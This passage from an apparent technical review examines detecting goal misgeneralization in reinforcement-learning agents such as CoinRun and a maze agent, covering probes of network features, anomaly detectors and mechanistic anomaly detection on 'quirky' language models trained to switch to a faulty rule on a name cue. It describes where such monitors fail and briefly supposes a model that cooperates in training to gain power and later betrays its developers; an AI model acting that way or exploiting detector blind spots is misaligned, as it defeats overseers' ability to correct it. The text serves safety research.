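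Asking for help at random, with a probability that the researchers tuned before the test, again outperformed more sophisticated methods in several environments. No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Policies trained with access to the expert and the test tasks did much better in most of the harder environments. When the candidate policies came from this training, performance rose substantially in 10 environments, so the main weakness of the ordinary methods was their simple rules for deciding when to ask, such as a threshold on one score.

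The researchers also varied the input to the policies trained on the test tasks. In 15 of the 19 environments, policies given raw observations did better than those given only the novice's activations or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to perform tasks by itself does not acquire uncertainty information that others can easily extract. The advantage of raw observations was clearer in the Procgen games and robot tasks than in the gridworlds, whose observations are already compact descriptions of the scene.

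This agrees with the moved-coin result, so the weakness of internal signals is less likely to be specific to one agent. But the benchmark does not test goal misgeneralization. Although it uses the same modified version of Procgen as the moved-coin experiment, its CoinRun task trains the novice on easy levels and tests it on hard ones. The hard levels have more complex terrain, but the proxy goal and the intended goal do not conflict in them.

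Some of the best results probably came from detecting a lack of skill. In a gridworld where the gap in a strip of lava moves further away as the level grows, two methods came close to the best achievable performance. One used a score based on the margin between the top two actions, and the other was a version of Deep SVDD that received the novice's activations and action probabilities. The researchers suggest that the danger of the lava produces a clean boundary between confident and uncertain actions, but a CoinRun agent faces no comparable danger when it runs past a coin.

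The benchmark's method of choosing thresholds would also favour alarms that detect a lack of skill. The researchers cannot use the expert or the test tasks in advance, so they simulate both. They train a weakened copy of the novice, use the ordinary novice as the expert, and choose the threshold that works best for this pair on the training tasks. On ordinary CoinRun levels, however, both agents could have learned to seek the wall. The weakened copy would then fail by falling into lava or hitting monsters, never by ignoring a coin that the other agent would pursue. A threshold chosen this way could predict falls very well but be useless for detecting a conflict between goals.

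The simulation did not always work, even for changes in difficulty. The researchers left out environments where they could not build a suitable weakened novice. In most of the rest, choosing thresholds with full knowledge of the test tasks improved results only a little further, but CoinRun and one other environment were notable exceptions.

The preprint's finding that logit-based scores often beat Deep SVDD needs particular caution, because the main text and appendix give opposite rules for when the novice asks for help. In the main text, it hands over control when an observation lies far from the familiar centre. In the appendix, it does so when the anomaly score is low. This may be a writing error. If the code followed the appendix, however, the novice using Deep SVDD asked for help on the most familiar observations, and the poor results would be little evidence of how well the method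 detects novelty.

### Later work on when to ask

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication of the moved-coin experiment. The closest follow-ups either study requests for help in general or study agents' learned goals without using an alarm.

Duo, a software package by one of the same researchers, provides tools for the yield-and-request problem and uses random requests in CoinRun as its introductory example. Its documentation page *Skyline* explains why the upper bound comes from a trained policy instead of human judgement. People may not know when an AI agent needs help, because situations that are difficult for the agent may be easy for people, and vice versa. This is a good reason not to rely on human judgement, but it applies less to a misplaced coin, because anyone who knows the intended goal can see the agent running past the coin.

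In work on language models, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents recognise when they lack information and need to ask a person. Most of the leading models tested failed confidently, forming a wrong belief and producing a plausible but incorrect result without ever asking. The benchmark scores requests with ASK-F1, which combines *precision*, the share of requests that were needed, with *recall*, the share of needed requests that the agent made. An agent therefore cannot score well by asking about everything.

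A measure of this kind would have shown how badly the random baseline in CoinRun times its requests. Suppose an episode lasts 200 timesteps and a request counts as needed if it falls within the ten timesteps before the first divergence. An agent that asks at random in 10% of timesteps has about a 65% chance of asking at least once in those ten, so its recall looks respectable. But only 5% of its requests fall in that window, so its precision is low. If ASK-F1 is the usual F1 score, twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, the agent scores about 0.09 out of 1.

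*HiL-Bench* also reports that models can be trained to judge when to ask. Reinforcement learning with a reward based on ASK-F1 improved both the requests and the task results of a 32-billion-parameter model, and the gains carried over to other domains. To apply this to a proxy goal, designers would need training cases in which asking was the right response to a goal conflict, which in CoinRun means levels with misplaced coins.

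Brown and Young treat goal generalisation as a prediction problem, aiming to forecast before deployment how an agent will behave in new environments from how its designers trained it. With a reliable forecast that an agent would head for the wall, designers could work out which levels to test without waiting for the agent to express doubt. They would still need to recognise those levels when the agent encountered them.

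## Whether the agent's network represents the coin

A detector that reads an agent's activations can recognise a level with a misplaced coin only if the coin affects those activations. Trinh and colleagues (2024) concluded that their CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, but Hilton and colleagues (2020) found that a feature in another CoinRun agent's network responds to coins. Both findings could be correct, because the two groups studied different agents and layers and tested for different things.

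### Four claims about the coin

The statement that a network represents the coin can mean any of the following:

1. The coin changes at least one activation somewhere in the network.
2. A decoder can recover the coin's position from the activations of some layer.
3. That information reaches the layer that a detector reads.
4. The policy uses the information to choose actions.

The usual CoinRun agents have no memory, and each layer receives its input only from earlier ones. If $c$ is the coin's position and $h_\ell$ the activations after stage $\ell$ of the network, then

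$$I(c; h_{\ell+1}) \le I(c; h_\ell),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Information about the coin can disappear on the way to the output, but it cannot come back. Moving the coin changes the pixels, so it almost certainly changes some activation in the first layer, and the weakest claim is nearly always true. If the coin affects the agent's actions, on the other hand, it must also affect the last layer, because the network computes the actions from there.

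Different alarms depend on different claims.

| Alarm | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Entropy or maximum probability of the actions | The coin changes the action scores |
| Prediction errors of the critic, before the agent reaches the wall | The coin changes the value estimate |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | The coin changes the actions of at least one member |
| Novelty score from latent activations | The coin changes the layer that the detector reads by more than its ordinary variation |
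| Classifier trained on examples of misplaced coins | The classifier can decode the misplacement from the layer it reads |
| Detector with its own view of the screen | Nothing about the agent's network |

An alarm based on entropy is therefore likely to work poorly when the agent ignores the coin, but one based on latent activations may still work.

### A coin feature in the third layer

Hilton and colleagues trained a PPO agent for about 2 billion timesteps with the coin in its usual place at the end of the level. The network had five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by two dense layers, which combine information from all positions. The researchers broke the activations down into a few recurring patterns using non-negative matrix factorization, then looked at the screens that activated each pattern most. In the third convolutional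 layer, they found patterns for buzzsaws, enemies, platform edges and coins. Other layers were much harder to interpret.

They then estimated how much each activation contributed to the critic's value estimate. Let $a$ be the activations of the third layer and $F(a)$ the value that the rest of the network computes from them. The method, called integrated gradients, raises all the activations together from zero to their actual level and adds up the effect of each one:

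$$F(a) - F(0) = \sum_i a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha.$$

Coins usually contributed positively to the critic's estimate of the chance of completing the level. In one episode, this estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single timestep because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin. This is good evidence that something like a coin detector influenced the critic. But the shape was also next to a wall, so the detector may have been responding to a coin beside a wall rather than to coins in general.

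The researchers also showed that the policy relied on the features for some other objects. When they edited the network's weights to remove the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels in which a buzzsaw killed the agent rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised it to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. They made a similar edit for enemies moving left, but not for coins.

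Ordinary levels also cannot show what value the network would assign to a coin by itself. Hilton and colleagues give the example of a value estimate that should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the long wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both rules work equally well in training but give different values to a coin in the middle of a level.

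### What happens when the coin moves

In 2021, Koch and colleagues ran this published agent on levels where the coin had been moved. It ignored the coin, as their own agents had. So although the agent had a coin feature in its third layer, it had not learned to seek coins.

Koch and colleagues also repeated the analysis of the network's features. The value function generally no longer gave the coin positive credit. Several features still responded to screens with coins, but they did not separate the coins from buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none seemed to detect a coin regardless of its surroundings. Koch and colleagues called these results somewhat inconclusive, since the network was evidently sensitive to the coin in some way. In an episode where they tracked the value estimate at each step, it may have risen a little at the coin, but it rose far more as the agent approached the right-hand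 wall.

In a comment on this work, Hilton pointed out that the published agent had learned on the original CoinRun, while Koch and colleagues had modified the slightly different Procgen version. The original shows the agent's speed as two grey squares in the top left corner of the screen, which are missing from the Procgen version. Their test therefore changed more than the position of the coin. One of the missing squares affected the coin feature, which also responded to the signal for running right at full speed.

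Hilton also noted that Koch and colleagues had used the moved-coin levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure their effect on the value. The original coin feature could still have been there but contributed too little for the method to select it. If its contribution did fall, this might be because the layers below activate the feature less when the coin is in a new place, or because the layers above give the same activation less weight. A novelty detector that reads the third layer could still work in the second case, but would get a weaker signal from the feature in the first.

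Langosco and colleagues avoided the problem of game versions by testing an agent trained on the Procgen version. Across 950 images, they found that a visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate at any stage of a level. They also measured how sensitive the estimate was to each pixel. It was at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin, but they could not rule out that the coin was somewhat important.

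One of their results suggests that the coin may still have affected the policy. They measured how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see, and agents trained with the coin always at the end missed visible coins less often than that. If seeing the coin made the difference, some information about it must have reached the last layer. Armstrong and colleagues were more cautious about a similar gap. Their agent beat a script that ignored the screen, but they thought this might be only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

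### How the findings could fit together

| Study | Agent's training | Where the researchers looked | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilton and colleagues | Original version | Third convolutional layer | A feature responds to coins and raises the value estimate |
| Koch and colleagues | Original version, tested on modified Procgen levels | Features and value estimate | Responses to coins depend on their surroundings |
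| Langosco and colleagues | Procgen version | Value estimate | The coin makes no discernible difference |
| Trinh and colleagues | Procgen version | Last layer before the outputs | A help policy trained on this layer does not seem to respond to the coin |

The choice of layer could explain much of the disagreement. In Hilton and colleagues' network, each activation in the third layer depends on a 24 by 24 pixel patch of the 64 by 64 screen. In training, the patch around a coin usually included part of the wall. When the coin is moved to a ledge, the wall is no longer in the patch, and a filter that learned to respond to both may respond less. The remaining response then passes through dense layers that were trained only on coins near the end of a level. Those coins never appeared in the left half of the screen, because the agent is always at the centre and approaches from the left. The third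 layer might therefore respond to a misplaced coin without any noticeable effect on the last layer.

The networks also differed. Hilton and colleagues deliberately used fewer convolutional layers than usual and found that this concentrated the object features in one layer. Their agent trained for ten times as long as those of Langosco and colleagues. Nobody has shown that the agents in the later studies had the same coin feature.

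Finally, the methods measure different things. Suppose $c$ is 1 when the coin is in view, $w$ is 1 when the wall is in view, and the critic computes $\min(1, c + w)$. When both are in view, integrated gradients give each half the credit, but erasing the coin would leave the value at 1. Hilton and colleagues could therefore find that the coin contributes positively at the end of a level. Langosco and colleagues, who compare screens with and without the coin, would find no effect there. This does not explain the results in the middle of a level, where the wall is out of view and the formula predicts that a coin would raise the value from 0 to 1.

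### A maze agent that does track its goal

Researchers have found much clearer evidence in a maze agent that also pursues a proxy goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent trained with cheese placed at random in the top right 5-by-5 region of each maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separated, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple model using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the routes separated predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy.

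One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high activations followed the cheese wherever the researchers placed it.

To test whether the policy used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. The agent's preferred action at the point of separation changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so the network probably tracks the cheese in other ways too.

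This agent clearly satisfies three of the four claims. The cheese changes the activations, researchers can read its position from them, and the policy uses it. The study does not settle whether the last layer also preserves the position in a form that a novelty detector could detect.

The difference from CoinRun probably comes from training. The cheese moved around within its region, so locating it helped the agent reach it, whereas a CoinRun agent could find the coin by finding the wall. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 such maze agents, with regions ranging from a single square to 15 by 15 squares. Looking for cheese channels in all 15 agents would show how much the goal has to move in training before a network tracks it.

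The cheese channels look promising as the basis for an alarm. In training, their high activations should have appeared mainly in the part of the grid that matches the top right region. A detector calibrated to the normal range for each position could respond as soon as cheese appeared elsewhere, but it would also respond when the agent was about to go to the cheese as intended.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

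Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels by eye. A more systematic approach is to train a *probe*, a separate model that predicts a property of the input from a layer's activations. A *linear probe* computes a weighted sum of the activations, while a *nonlinear probe* is usually a small neural network.

A linear probe can fail to detect information that a network represents. Suppose two activations can each be 1 or −1, and the coin is on a ledge exactly when they differ. Their product is −1 when the coin is on a ledge and 1 when it isn't, but a linear probe, which applies a threshold to a weighted sum, can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns against treating a failed linear probe as evidence that a network lacks the structure being tested for.

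The same caution applies to early results on game-playing agents. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) reports that linear probes recovered little about the game state from trained PPO agents compared with other networks, and describes this as a first attempt that needs more thorough investigation.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid towards a goal square. They used probes to predict, from the model's activations and a cell's coordinates, whether that cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding outside the grid. The nonlinear probe was right about 70% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the linear probe. The nonlinear probe correctly labelled 83–99% of goal cells, but it also labelled many neighbouring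 cells as the goal.

The researchers infer that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. However, the format of the probe may explain part of the gap. For a cell at $(x, y)$ and activations $h$, a linear probe's score for "goal" has the form

$$w \cdot h + ux + vy + b.$$

A change in $h$ shifts this score by the same amount for every cell, so the probe has almost no way to place the goal in different cells on different grids. It would fail even if two of the activations were the goal's coordinates, because checking whether a cell matches them requires multiplying those activations by $x$ and $y$. A linear probe that predicted the coordinates directly would succeed in that case. An experimenter looking for a coin should therefore try probes set up in more than one way before concluding that the network encodes the coin's position nonlinearly, let alone that it doesn't encode it.

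Nonlinear probes have the opposite weakness, since a powerful one can learn the answers itself. The usual control is to train an identical probe on shuffled labels. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a nonlinear probe for object colour in six language models had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82–88% of the time. The shuffled control scored 88–99%, so the probe's result was no evidence that the models' activations contained the colour.

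If linear and nonlinear probes both fail to find a feature, the case that the network doesn't represent it is stronger. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), a linear probe of the last layer of CLIP scored 0.066 for spatial relations and a nonlinear probe scored 0.086. A baseline that used only the words in the caption, without their order, scored 0.359. The paper concludes that the layer has lost the information rather than storing it in a complicated form. No one appears to have published a comparable test for the coin in CoinRun.

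Even when a probe can decode information from the agent's network, the agent may not use it. Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's choice of action changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Their probes' accuracy also fell from 75% to 60% once the model had finished reasoning. The researchers suggest that the activations shift from describing the map to selecting the next action, which would be a problem for a detector that reads only the last stage before an action.

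### A test at every layer

An experimenter could settle the question for CoinRun by decoding the coin at each layer of one agent, then running the same novelty detector at each layer. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a precedent for the decoding step, in which the same probe was trained separately on each layer of a puzzle-playing agent.

The coin and the wall need to vary independently across the screens used for probing, so that some screens show both, some show only one, and some show neither. On ordinary levels, a probe could appear to detect the coin by detecting the wall. The experimenter would train linear and nonlinear probes on some levels and test them on others, with shuffled labels as a control.

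Probing two more networks would help interpret the results. An agent trained with randomly placed coins would show what the probes can find when the coin matters for reward. An untrained network would show how much they can find because of the architecture alone, which can be a lot. Hermann and Lampinen decoded letter shapes from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

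Next, the experimenter would fit the same type of detector to each layer, using only ordinary levels, and compare each detector's scores just before the first divergence with those from twin episodes. Studies of image classifiers do not show which layer would be best. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds early layers promising for corrupted images, which also involve a covariate shift. But according to *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025), middle layers can be less sensitive to shifts than the layer just before the output. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports that the best combination of layers varies between datasets.

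Early layers are also so large that a small change can be hard to detect. Suppose a layer has 32,768 activations, as in the maze agent, and that on familiar screens they are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. If a misplaced object shifts one activation in each of 11 channels by 5, the squared distance from the mean rises by $11 \times 25 = 275$. The standard deviation of that squared distance on familiar screens is 256, so the AUROC is only about 0.78. A detector restricted to those 11 channels would reach about 0.99, but choosing them requires knowing which object matters. Averaging each channel over the whole screen, a common shortcut, would discard the coin's position.

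If the probes found the coin in the third layer but not in the last, Hilton and colleagues' feature would be compatible with Trinh and colleagues' negative result, and designers could get an earlier warning by moving the detector to the third layer. If the probes also found it in the last layer, the weakness would be in the detector, not the agent's network.

Finally, the experimenter could test whether the policy uses the decoded coin signal by removing it from the activations, much as Hilton and colleagues did for buzzsaws, and checking whether the agent's action probabilities change. If they don't, no detector based on those probabilities could respond to the coin, even if a probe could easily find it.

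## Detecting that a familiar action has an unusual cause

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* tests whether a model produces an output for the same reason as in training, even when the input and output both look ordinary. This seems well suited to goal misgeneralization, where each of the agent's moves can look normal. But whether it would catch a misplaced coin depends on whether the detector tries to explain why the agent runs right or why running right earns reward. If the agent's network represents the coin but its policy does not use that information, the coin plays no part in causing the agent's moves, though it still affects whether they earn reward.

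### The normal reason for an output

Paul Christiano introduced the idea in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when its outputs may be misleading. In the main example, a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In the training data, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the cameras, the model will still predict footage of a diamond, but the explanation that held in the training data no longer applies.

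More formally, let $f(x)$ be a number that summarises the model's output on input $x$, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. For a new input $x^*$, the detector estimates how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the same reasons that made $f$ vary in training, where $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the training average. A strange input need not cause an alarm if the model handles it in the usual way, and an ordinary-looking input can cause one if the model does not.

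No one yet knows how to build such a detector in general. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into defining what an explanation is, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether one of them accounts for a particular case. Even the last step may be impossible for some pairs of mechanisms. The centre's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers, which checks whether $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes for every $a$, but so do some composite numbers, such as 561. These pass for a different reason, and the test doesn't show which reason applies. Christiano gave a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart well enough to rule out sensor tampering.

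A later post, the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, reports that nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. Work on it is mostly on hold while the centre studies why models perform well.

### Explaining an action and explaining its success

Christiano's definition does not specify $f$. For a CoinRun agent, $f$ could be the probability of running right on a given screen, or the reward the agent earns on a given level. These two choices give opposite results on a level where the coin has been moved.

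Suppose the detector explains the action:

1. In training, the agent runs right because its network has learned to head for the wall, and the coin's position plays no part.
2. On a moved-coin level, the same computation makes it run right.
3. The detector raises an alarm only if the usual computation does not account for the action.
4. The detector therefore stays silent as the agent runs past the coin.

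Now suppose it explains the action's success:

1. In training, running to the wall earned reward because the coin lay beside the wall.
2. On a moved-coin level, the coin is somewhere else.
3. The detector raises an alarm if a condition that made the action succeed in training no longer holds.
4. The detector can therefore respond as soon as it has information about the coin's new position, which may be before the first divergence.

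The first premise about the action is an empirical claim that may be only roughly true. Langosco and colleagues' results do not rule out that a visible coin has some influence on the policy. But the premise holds better the more completely an agent has learned the proxy goal, so this detector is least useful for the agents where detection matters most.

The second argument also departs from the original vault example. In that example, the cameras show the desired result, and the detector must determine whether it happened for the wrong reason. When a CoinRun agent misses the coin, there is no success to explain, so the detector must predict a failure instead. Christiano describes this use in *Returning to ARC* (2026), arguing that if researchers understood why a model's predictions are good in training, they could predict when a change of conditions would make those predictions worse. He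 gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### What an explanation of success requires

A detector that explains success needs the correct rule for what earns the reward. A model trained to predict reward on ordinary levels might learn that reaching the wall earns it, and that explanation would still seem to hold on every level where the coin has been moved. The designers would have to supply the rule themselves, for example from the game's code.

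The detector also needs the coin's location, which can come from the screen or the game state if the agent's activations don't provide it. The agent's critic cannot replace the true reward, because its estimate is also an output of the agent and may be high near the wall for the same reason it was in training.

Finally, the explanation must have the right level of detail. Suppose a coin lies directly in the agent's path, halfway through a level. The detector will raise a false alarm if the explanation is that the coin lies beside the wall, but not if the explanation is that the coin lies on the agent's route.

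Christiano recognised this problem in the vault example. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in training, a new defence against a robber is also an unusual reason for the diamond to stay safe, so a detector might flag it as readily as tampering. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi, a former researcher at the centre, expects such false alarms to be common and suspects that even a robber with a slightly different drill could cause one.

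Christiano's proposed rule for deciding which reasons to trust depends heavily on the training data. Designers choose a limit $\varepsilon$ on the share of training successes that might have had bad causes. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the successes could be the complete set of good reasons. The detector raises an alarm if at least one such set fails to explain the new case.

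Suppose 98% of an agent's training rewards came from coins at the wall and 2% from coins it ran into on the way. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, coins at the wall could be the only good reason, so the detector would flag a coin in the agent's path. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, every acceptable set must include both reasons, so the detector would accept the coin. In standard CoinRun training, all the rewards come from coins at the wall, so no choice of $\varepsilon$ would make the detector accept a coin in the agent's path.

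Christiano also suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and looking for the earliest event that affects both. The diamond being safe is such an event, whether or not someone had to defend it. In CoinRun, touching the coin both earns the reward and ends the level, so it could be the event to look for wherever the coin is. Christiano did not develop this into a working method.

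### Experiments on "quirky" language models

Experiments so far have tested the simpler task of detecting when a model switches from one way of answering to another. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so it accepts 12 + 14 = 36.

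At each layer, the researchers trained a probe to predict Alice's answers. Their detector used Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the probes' combined outputs lay from their usual values. They fitted the detector only on Alice's easiest questions, and it separated Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest with an AUROC of 0.95.

This detector could have succeeded just by recognising the name. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They fitted detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with 12 other names of each type. This made detection harder on most tasks.

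The researchers fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried many detectors. Some used the model's activations, and others used *attribution*, an estimate of how much altering each part of the network would change the answer. *Online* detectors learned only from the trusted Alice questions, while *offline* detectors also had the unlabelled test questions.

The best online detector had an average AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. The best offline detector, which gives extra weight to directions where the test activations vary unusually widely, averaged 0.936 and 0.791. AUROC varied widely between tasks. The table gives the AUROC of an online detector that used Mahalanobis distance on activations, averaged over layers.

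| Task | Mistral | Llama | Did Llama learn to switch rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.89 | 0.93 | Yes |
| Multiplication | 0.86 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Population of a city | 0.87 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.60 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.81 | 0.51 | No |

Llama had not learned to treat the two types of name differently in the hemisphere task, so its result there is not a failure of detection. The population and sentiment results are more worrying, although the population task had a flaw. Nearly all of Alice's easy questions had the answer "true" and none of the hard ones did, so a detector could have reacted to the change in answers. Mistral's detector still worked despite this flaw.

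EleutherAI's *mad research update*, an earlier report by the group behind these studies, gave an average AUROC of 0.87 for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, while the later paper gives 0.816. The group found the Llama results discouraging. In *mad research update 2*, it concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that these methods do not reliably detect, and it lowered the priority of further work on the methods.

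The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral worked even when Bob's rule gave the correct answer, which fits the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection well. Its average AUROC was 0.828 on questions where Alice's and Bob's rules agree and 0.790 where they disagree, so it was not relying on wrong answers. But it may not have been detecting a difference in reasoning. Its success depended closely on the distance between the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, and a representation of the type of name could produce that distance.

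Attribution detectors sometimes found a difference that activation detectors did not. On Mistral, in a task about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, an attribution detector reached 0.957 with its scores combined across layers, while the same type of detector applied to activations reached only 0.513. But on average, attribution detectors did no better than the others, and combining attributions with activations did not help.

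Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare how a network's outputs on new and trusted inputs depend on its weights. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how much each one alters the loss on a new input and on a set of trusted inputs. Losses on inputs that rely on the same parts of the network should rise and fall together, so a low correlation with the trusted inputs suggests an unusual mechanism.

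This approach separated Bob's addition questions perfectly (AUROC of 1) with only Alice's questions as the trusted set. The test used only the two original names, kept the difficulty the same and let the detector compare the test questions with one another. Several of Johnston and colleagues' simpler detectors also reached 1 on addition under harder conditions, so this result does not show that the new method is better.

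### A switch between rules and a rule that never changes

A quirky model has learned two rules and a cue for choosing between them. If $r_A$ is the correct rule and $r_B$ the faulty one, its answer to a question $x$ is roughly

$$g\,r_A(x) + (1-g)\,r_B(x),$$

where $g$ is 1 for an Alice-like name and 0 for a Bob-like name. Every trusted example has $g = 1$, and the detector has to notice when $g$ becomes 0. Fine-tuning rewarded the model for representing this cue, because it could not choose the right answer without it.

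A CoinRun agent that seeks the wall follows the same rule in training and on moved-coin levels. To imitate it with a language model, researchers would have to train models only on questions where Alice's and Bob's rules agree, then select one that had learned Bob's rule. That model would use Bob's rule to produce its trusted answers, all of which would be correct. On a later question where the rules disagree, it would answer wrongly by following the same rule.

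This also makes it hard to assemble a trusted set. Keenan and colleagues point out that users of their method must trust the mechanisms behind the examples as well as the outputs. Episodes in which a CoinRun agent gets the coin at the wall have the right outcome, but a detector trained on them may treat seeking the wall as normal.

Matolcsi makes a similar objection about a model that behaves well in training only to gain power. When it later turns on its developers, it does so for the same reason it cooperated before. A definition of the "usual reason" broad enough to avoid false alarms might therefore also cover the betrayal.

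A detector that explains actions might still respond slightly to a misplaced coin. Suppose 100 equally strong features make the agent run right on both an ordinary screen and one with a moved coin, and the coin adds another feature with a weight of zero. The agent ignores the coin, but Keenan and colleagues' random changes would make that weight slightly positive or negative. If all the weights changed by similar amounts, the correlation between the agent's preferences on the two screens would be $\sqrt{100/101} \approx 0.995$, almost the same as without the coin.

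Their method makes larger changes in directions that have little effect on the trusted examples. If the coin's weight varied ten times as much as the other weights, the correlation would fall to about 0.71, which might trigger an alarm. But an unfamiliar feature would have triggered it, and a coin directly in the agent's path could do so just as easily.

The maze agent that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner is a more promising case, because two different mechanisms may drive its moves. If designers had a set of moves that they knew the cheese had caused, a detector might recognise those caused by the corner. In training, though, the cheese was always near the corner, so most moves served both goals. To collect such a set, designers would need mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, and in those mazes they could see the agent's choice without a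 detector.

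## Detectors given information about the possible goals

Designers must already know that there are two goals to compare before they can collect mazes where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the corner. A detector for goal-relevant novelty also needs information about both goals, because if it is given the best actions for only one, it cannot detect when the other requires a different action.

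A detector can't determine the intended goal from training data that fits more than one goal. Suppose one team wants its CoinRun agent to get the coin, and another wants its agent to reach the right-hand wall. Both train on the ordinary levels and end up with the same wall-seeking agent. When the coin moves to a ledge, only the first team needs an alarm. A detector built from the agent, its training data and the new screen has the same inputs for both teams, so it must give both the same output. At best, it can prompt each team to choose between two candidate goals, but it needs to be given those candidates, and someone has to state which one was intended.

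The detector also needs an input that preserves the difference between the goals. For example, the screen shows where the coin is, but the agent's last layer may not encode the coin's position.

Training the agent to report such conflicts itself may not work either. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a fallible evaluator rewards an agent for honesty, the agent may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of being honest, even if the evaluator was right throughout training.

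Designers can supply the missing information in several ways.

| Information beyond the training data | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled examples from the new conditions | Where do the candidate goals conflict? |
| A person's answers about a few of those examples | Which candidate is the intended goal? |
| A description of the task in words | Does this scene threaten the task? |
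| The correct reward in the new conditions | Does the agent fail there? |
| Records of how similar agents behaved | Which goal has this agent probably learned? |

The help policies that Trinh and colleagues trained on moved-coin levels had the correct reward there, which an alarm normally would not.

### Predictors trained to disagree

When several rules fit the training data, ordinary training tends to find the simplest, and several members of an ordinary ensemble may learn the same one. Two methods from 2022 use unlabelled examples from new conditions to push predictors towards different rules. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could sort them by animal or by background, and the two rules give different answers only on pictures such as a cow in the desert.

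Their method, DivDis, has three steps:

1. Train one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which learns to label the training data correctly.
2. At the same time, penalise every pair of heads whose predictions on the unlabelled examples depend on each other.
3. Ask a person to label the few new examples on which the heads disagree most, and keep the most accurate head.

For heads $f_1, \dots, f_N$, the training loss is

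$$\sum_i L_{train}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{reg}(f_i).$$

$L_{train}$ measures errors on the training data, and $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the new examples. $L_{reg}$ keeps the share of new examples that each head assigns to each label close to an expected share. The method penalizes mutual information rather than rewarding disagreement, because a head that always predicted the opposite of another would disagree completely while using the same feature. The mutual information between those two heads would be as high as if their predictions were identical.

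Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate predictors one after another. In their method, D-BAT, the first predictor $h_1$ learns in the ordinary way. The second, $h_2$, minimises

$$\sum_{\text{training}} L(h_2(x), y) + \alpha \sum_{\text{new}} -\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that $h_1$ and $h_2$ give to the same one of two labels. If both are 0.95, the penalty for agreement is 2.35. If one is 0.95 and the other 0.05, it is only 0.10.

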